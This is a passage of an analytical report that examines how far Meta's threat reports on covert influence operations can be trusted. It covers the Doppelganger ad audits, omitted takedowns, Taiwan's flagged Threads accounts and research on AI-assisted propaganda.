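Meta responds that no company should expect to catch everything alone. In March 2026, it argued that covert operators rarely stay on one platform and often come back after a takedown, so companies need to share leads and then investigate independently. In one example it gave, Meta supplied the lead by telling OpenAI about the Russian network in Africa that used AI, and OpenAI found the same operators on its own services and removed them. Governments can also prosecute the people responsible, which neither company can do. Nimmo and Hutchins likewise argued for sharing in 2023, because a detail one team considers minor may be what another team needs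 to solve a case.

The argument for sharing is convincing, but it also limits the claim about Meta's defenses. If those defenses depend on tips from AI companies, they will be weaker against operators who use models from a company that doesn't monitor misuse or who run a model on their own computers.

### What "less than 1%" measured

The best-known number in this debate comes from Clegg's December 2024 review of that year's elections. He wrote that "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1 percent of "all fact-checked misinformation". The figure covered the election periods for the European Parliament and in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil.

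The figure is a share of all misinformation that fact-checkers rated in those periods, including false claims about health or celebrities. AI's share of *election* misinformation could therefore have been higher. If a fifth of the total had concerned elections, politics and social topics, just under 1 percent of the total would be just under 5 percent of that part, which is still small. But fact-checkers can only rate what they choose to review, and they may not recognize AI text. The percentage is also based on ratings, so it doesn't show how many people saw each item.

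More importantly for Meta's threat reports, the 1 percent figure doesn't measure covert operations. An AI-written comment from an invented voter saying she dislikes a candidate contains nothing to fact-check. But a fake image that a real voter made and shared under his own name could count toward the figure. Clegg discussed covert networks separately, calling their gains from AI incremental, and gave no percentage for them.

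Meta can no longer produce the same figure. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025, so the program produced no ratings to count for the 2026 midterm elections. A new worldwide percentage would cover a different set of countries and could rise or fall for that reason alone.

### What Meta leaves out

Meta also decides which of its findings to publish. In December 2025, it wrote that its report was "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements". The reports are supposed to cover influence networks in full, but the August 2026 report left some out. Meta said it had removed several clusters of accounts linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind Doppelganger, but described only one, as an example. Its claim that all the networks used AI covers those it had "disrupted and shared in this report", so it may not apply to those it left out.

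Leaving out a minor cluster from a known operation probably does little harm, but a case from India is more troubling. A Washington Post investigation from September 2023, as summarized by The Wire, found that Facebook's investigators in the United States had traced a network of accounts posing as Kashmiris to a building of the Indian army's Chinar Corps in Srinagar. The accounts posted in bursts and used similar wording. One employee called the case "open-and-shut".

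Facebook's staff in India objected to a takedown because they feared arrest and treason charges. Police had raided Twitter's offices there in May 2021, and two former executives told the Post that they thought the fear was genuine. The network stayed up for about a year, until Clegg consulted the company's top lawyers and ruled that the accounts should be removed. Facebook then took the network down without announcing it.

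In this case, the behavioral signals worked, but the company was afraid to act on them and took a year to do so. That kind of failure can leave users unprotected whether or not the operators have AI. Meta also didn't announce the removal, which shows that its published record can omit a government operation that its own investigators considered clear-cut. The Indian case may be an exception, since Meta later named Pakistan's military in March 2026, but readers can't count the removals that Meta never announced.

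The reports also contain almost nothing about influence operators' use of Meta's own AI. Clegg wrote that Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. He didn't say how many came from covert operations, or how many similar requests got through. Meta excluded misuse of its AI products from the December 2025 report and promised more on the subject in the future.

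The August 2026 report has a section on misuse of Meta's models, but it concerns hacking. Nearly 92 percent of the requests that Meta's cyber classifier flagged over about a month involved code for exploiting software flaws. A classifier built to detect hacking wouldn't flag a request for fifty friendly comments about a mayor. In its entries on influence networks, Meta didn't identify the company whose API the Israeli operation used, or say whether any network had used Meta's models. In some cases it may not know, because anyone can download its Llama models and run them privately, leaving Meta with no record of the requests.

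## How have outside researchers used and tested the reports?

Outside researchers rarely see the data behind Meta's reports, but Meta has given some of them an early look at particular networks. On August 26, 2020, Facebook gave the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, part of a network focused on Venezuela, Mexico and Bolivia. Five days later, the company removed 55 Facebook accounts, 42 Pages and 36 Instagram accounts and attributed them to CLS Strategies, a US communications firm.

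In the Stanford study *Bolivarian Factions*, Cryst, Ponce de León and colleagues (2020) used public records to connect some of the assets to people who worked at the firm Facebook had named. They also found that the firm had worked, or was still working, for the Bolivian government.

Facebook gave similar previews to Graphika, the network analysis firm, which published its own studies alongside the takedown notices. Researchers who get a preview can check whether the accounts belong together and who might be behind them, but not whether Facebook missed part of the network, because Facebook chose what to send.

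Other researchers work from the published notices. Disinfodex, a database launched in 2020, indexes disclosures by Facebook and other companies together with reports by independent investigators. It makes cases easier to compare, but it can only be as complete as the disclosures it draws on.

Meta also uses information from outside researchers and public reporting. In its February 2025 report, Meta said that public reporting had helped its investigation of the Benin network. In August 2026, it credited GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, with first drawing attention to a fake research institute that a Russian network used to disguise opinion surveys in Moldova.

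### What an outsider can recheck

When Meta removes a network, the network's posts disappear from public view. Meta keeps data on removed networks in its Influence Operations Research Archive, but only vetted researchers can use it. Everyone else has to rely on the examples in Meta's reports, copies people saved before the removal, and the threat indicators (technical traces of the networks) that Meta publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

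The indicators are most useful for following an operation beyond Meta's platforms. For the Benin network, Meta listed an X account and the domain of a fake Harris campaign site, both of which an outsider could investigate. But it listed the Facebook assets only as "16 accounts" and "6 Pages", without naming them. Meta also warned that an account that shares an operation's links isn't necessarily part of it, since real users may share them too.

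Finding operations that Meta hasn't disclosed has also become harder. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts as they spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academic and nonprofit researchers who apply for access. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for giving researchers data were too burdensome and left them with partial or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU catches Meta letting under 13s slip through on Instagram and Facebook*.

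Outsiders can often recheck an operation's websites, its accounts on other platforms, its ads in some countries and any company named in public records. Meta keeps the evidence that matters most for attribution, such as logins, devices and payments, as well as information about followers. The Ghanaian network in the February 2025 report had about 880,000 Instagram followers. Meta concluded that many were probably fake because the vast majority were outside Ghana, but nobody else could have checked this after the takedown.

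This private evidence is also why some researchers value the reports. Outside analysts may be able to show that fifty accounts behave alike, but they usually can't show which firm runs them. Josh Goldstein, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that the reports make "some of the strongest attributions in the field", according to the center. He argued that people should know when politicians or marketing firms use fake accounts to join public debate.

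Camille François and evelyn douek are more critical. They argued in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting about Information Operations* (2021) that this kind of reporting grew by accident, and that the companies' categories and incentives shape what the public sees. Both judgments can be right, since Meta may be very reliable about who ran a network it names but much less informative about how much activity it missed or classified as something else.

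The Social Design Agency (SDA), one of the Russian companies behind Doppelganger, has also used Meta's publications. Its leaked documents include an undated study of how far its propaganda had penetrated Europe. The study took figures from Meta's report under the EU's disinformation code and tried to estimate, from fact-checkers' work, how much of the misinformation was SDA's. It judged the campaign a success in France and Germany and recommended expanding to Italy and Spain. The study is weak evidence of whether the campaign worked, because SDA sells influence and has an interest in treating exposure as proof of impact.

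### Doppelganger: the ads Meta blocked and the ads that ran

Doppelganger is the best available test of Meta's reporting, because outsiders could independently count many of the operation's ads. Meta first reported the operation in September 2022, at the same time as two outside groups, and soon attributed it to SDA and another Russian company, Structura. The EU sanctioned both companies in 2023. By February 2025, Meta had published ten updates on the operation and more than 6,000 threat indicators.

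In August 2023 Meta called Doppelganger the most aggressively persistent Russian operation but said the operation had little impact on its platforms. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits online platforms, tested that claim with Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the archive has to include all ads aimed at people in the EU, even those that advertisers don't declare as political.

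In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin labeled more than 3,000 ads by hand and used them to train a language model to recognize political ads from their text. They then searched for ads on different Pages that copied, reworded or translated one another, and found 3,826 pro-Russian ads that ran in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. They put the operation's scale at five to ten times what earlier investigators had found, mostly by searching for suspicious Pages and domains by hand.

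The auditors added up the reach of each ad and got a total of more than 38 million accounts. This method counts a person who saw ten of the ads ten times, so the number of different people reached is unknown but certainly lower. Press coverage misreported the total as 38 million users.

Meta moderated less than 20 percent of these ads, often late. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, for example, the operators ran 222 ads in France that mentioned Israel, some of which accused Ukraine's president of diverting weapons that were then used against Israelis. Meta moderated 23 percent of these ads, but only after the moderated ads had reached about 385,500 accounts.

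The 20 percent figure covers only the ads that Meta flagged as undeclared political advertising. Meta may have removed others by shutting down the Pages behind them. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) covers 568 of the operation's ads and reports that the ads and their Pages typically disappeared within a day. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* describes 98 Facebook ads found within one month of 2024. By then, the Pages behind them were already down or out of use.

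Removal within a day is fast by most standards, but it may not hurt an operator who uses each Page only once. In November 2023, one ad reached more than 4,130 people in Germany in a single day. Meta's system approved 34 more copies of it over the following weekend.

### What the leaked files added

That example comes from *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025), a later audit by AI Forensics, CheckFirst and Reset Tech. The audit used thousands of internal SDA files that an anonymous source had leaked to two news organizations. The files included 452 cartoons, 624 planning documents and 480 screenshots of the tool advertisers use to manage Facebook ads.

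The auditors compared the cartoons with images from 6,220 Doppelganger ads, using a technique that recognizes a picture despite small changes such as an added border. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 ads. About two-thirds of the matched cartoons appeared in an ad within a week of being drawn, and at least three appeared the same day. This is strong evidence that SDA supplied those ads. It also shows that SDA could still get ads onto Facebook after the United States sanctioned it in March 2024. On April 3, for example, two ads with cartoons drawn the day before reached about 11,300 and 9,200 accounts in France.

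In total, the auditors had more than 8,000 ads from France, Germany, Poland and Italy, from August 2023 to October 2024. The Ad Library doesn't give exact prices, so they estimated Meta's revenue from the ads using the prices in SDA's 2022 screenshots, which averaged $3.22 per thousand accounts reached. Their detailed calculation comes to $330,616, although their summary gives about $338,000. At that price, either figure implies a combined reach of roughly 100 million, again counting many people more than once.

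The estimate is less certain than the ad count. It assumes that prices stayed the same for two years and that SDA was responsible for all the ads, but only 360 are directly linked to its cartoons. The click estimate is weaker still, because the audit gives 123,000 in one place and 192,000 in another.

| Study | Period | Countries | Ads | Combined reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and colleagues, 2024 | August 2023 to March 2024 | France, Germany | 3,826 | Over 38 million |
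| Alliance4Europe | One month in 2024 | France, Germany, Poland, Italy | 98 | Not given |
| Bouchaud and colleagues, 2025 | August 2023 to October 2024 | France, Germany, Poland, Italy | Over 8,000 | Roughly 100 million, implied by the cost estimate |

The leak also contains some of the best independent evidence that Meta's defenses worked. In notes from June 2024, SDA staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed replacing links to fake news sites with images that had no links, and using less political text. Meta later reported the same change and attributed it to blocking the operation's domains. The staff had no reason to exaggerate Meta's success in their own notes, so its defenses were probably hindering them by then.

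The files also include minutes from June 2023 that mention using ChatGPT to create memes and cartoons, including some in the style of Monet and Kandinsky. Meta described Doppelganger's AI images more than a year later, in August 2024.

### Can Meta and the auditors both be right?

In February 2025, a month after the second audit came out, Meta repeated that it was blocking the "vast majority" of Doppelganger's attempts to run ads, typically before anyone saw them. Meta didn't respond to the audit's ad count or revenue estimate in its section on the operation.

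These claims are compatible because they measure different things. If the operators had submitted 80,000 ads and Meta had blocked 72,000, Meta could truthfully say it had blocked 90 percent, and auditors would still find 8,000 ads in the library. Only Meta knows how many ads it blocked, and the auditors can count only those that ran.

Meta's February 2025 statement also concerned a later period, the end of 2024, and the company's defenses may have improved after the audits' data stops. But the earlier data shows little sign of improvement. The second audit's revenue estimate rises from about $26,000 a month in late 2023 to about $32,000 a month between April and July 2024. Since the auditors assumed a constant price, the reach of the ads they detected was growing.

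Meta's statements about Doppelganger were more incomplete than demonstrably false. Saying that it blocked most of the ads left out that thousands got through and that a sanctioned company was still placing some of them. Meta's claim that the operation had little impact is harder to judge without reach figures, which it didn't publish.

Meta deserves credit for making the audits possible. The 2024 auditors wrote that its Ad Library was more complete than those of X, Snapchat and Bing. But the library drops ads a year after they last run, and the 2025 team could match older ads to the leaked cartoons only because researchers had saved copies. The library also gives researchers less data on ads outside the EU. For example, DFRLab couldn't find the deleted ads aimed at Ukraine there.

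### The European case and the operation's new form

On April 30, 2024, about two weeks after the first audit, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the DSA. It suspected Meta of failing to meet its obligations on deceptive ads, disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behavior, according to EUbusiness. The Commission drew on Meta's risk assessment and public reports, among other material.

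More than two and a half years later, the Commission has not ruled on that part of the case. On November 30, 2026, it closed two other parts after Meta made binding commitments to simplify how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. It is still investigating misleading ads and disinformation, as well as the lack of an effective outside tool for monitoring elections in real time, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the remaining areas.

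On December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission criticized Meta for failing to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk, and suggested that it verify who is behind the ads it shows. The finding was not about influence operations, but some of the weaknesses overlap, since Doppelganger's operators also relied on disposable accounts and invented advertisers. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

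In August 2026, Meta reported that Doppelganger's daily activity had stopped suddenly in late January and resumed in March, with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta didn't explain the pause. In late May, the operators resumed targeting France and Germany but no longer targeted Israel.

The organizations behind Doppelganger now also run smaller campaigns with different methods. One SDA network promoted supposed local news sites about Ukraine and the EU, and its Pages had about 1,300 followers. A larger network, run by the state-linked organization ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm, spread propaganda and polled people with leading questions, then advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics.

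These campaigns would be harder to audit with the methods that worked on Doppelganger. The 2024 team found Doppelganger's ads largely because they repeated one another across many Pages, and a small network with its own brand and material leaves fewer duplicates. Meta attributes the shift to such networks to years of defensive pressure, which is plausible, but the shift may also reduce outside scrutiny.

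### The accounts that Taiwan found

In November 2026, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Meta's Threads platform to the company. They suspected the accounts of trying to influence the island's local elections on November 28, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

One government report covered 2,400 of the accounts. About 74 percent listed China as their location and 1 percent listed Russia. Most of the rest gave no location. The accounts fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, which suggested that somebody had created them in batches. Officials also told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos.

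Meta said it had removed the flagged accounts and that its systems had already disabled many of them. A Taiwanese official said the accounts typically posed as ordinary Taiwanese who posted about interests such as fortune-telling, then began criticizing the government and announced that they wouldn't vote. Meta's spokesperson, however, said that none of the accounts had posted about election topics and that most had no followers.

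They may have been describing different accounts, or disagreeing about what counts as an election topic. Outsiders can't tell without the posts. Meta also didn't say in its quoted statement who ran the accounts, so the removal doesn't confirm Taiwan's attribution to China. The government report was less definite than the officials, and referred to operators "in China or Russia".

Meta called these "low-quality fake accounts", a description that fits its everyday enforcement better than a CIB takedown. If Meta keeps them in that category, they may never appear as a network in a threat report.

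### Independent evidence on AI's effect

None of these tests isolates the effect of AI on an operation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a PNAS Nexus study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, comes closest. It examined DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, so the researchers could compare the operation before and after it adopted AI.

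After the site switched to AI-assisted articles, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from before or after the switch, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Since people at other outlets had written much of the earlier material, the operators got more articles of their own without an apparent loss of quality.

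This supports Meta's view that AI makes operators more productive. It also suggests that Meta's early description of AI use as "not very effective" was too dismissive, at least for written propaganda. A site that publishes more articles with the same effect on each reader could have more influence in total, if people find them.

The study can't show whether they did. Survey participants read the articles because researchers gave them the text, while a real operation has to win attention first. The site may also have changed in other ways around the time it adopted AI, and one website can't represent every kind of operation. The researchers didn't test whether AI helps fake accounts escape detection on Facebook or Instagram, so the study doesn't address Meta's main claim about its defenses. GPT-3 is also far weaker than the models available in 2026, so the study probably understates what an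 operator could do with those.
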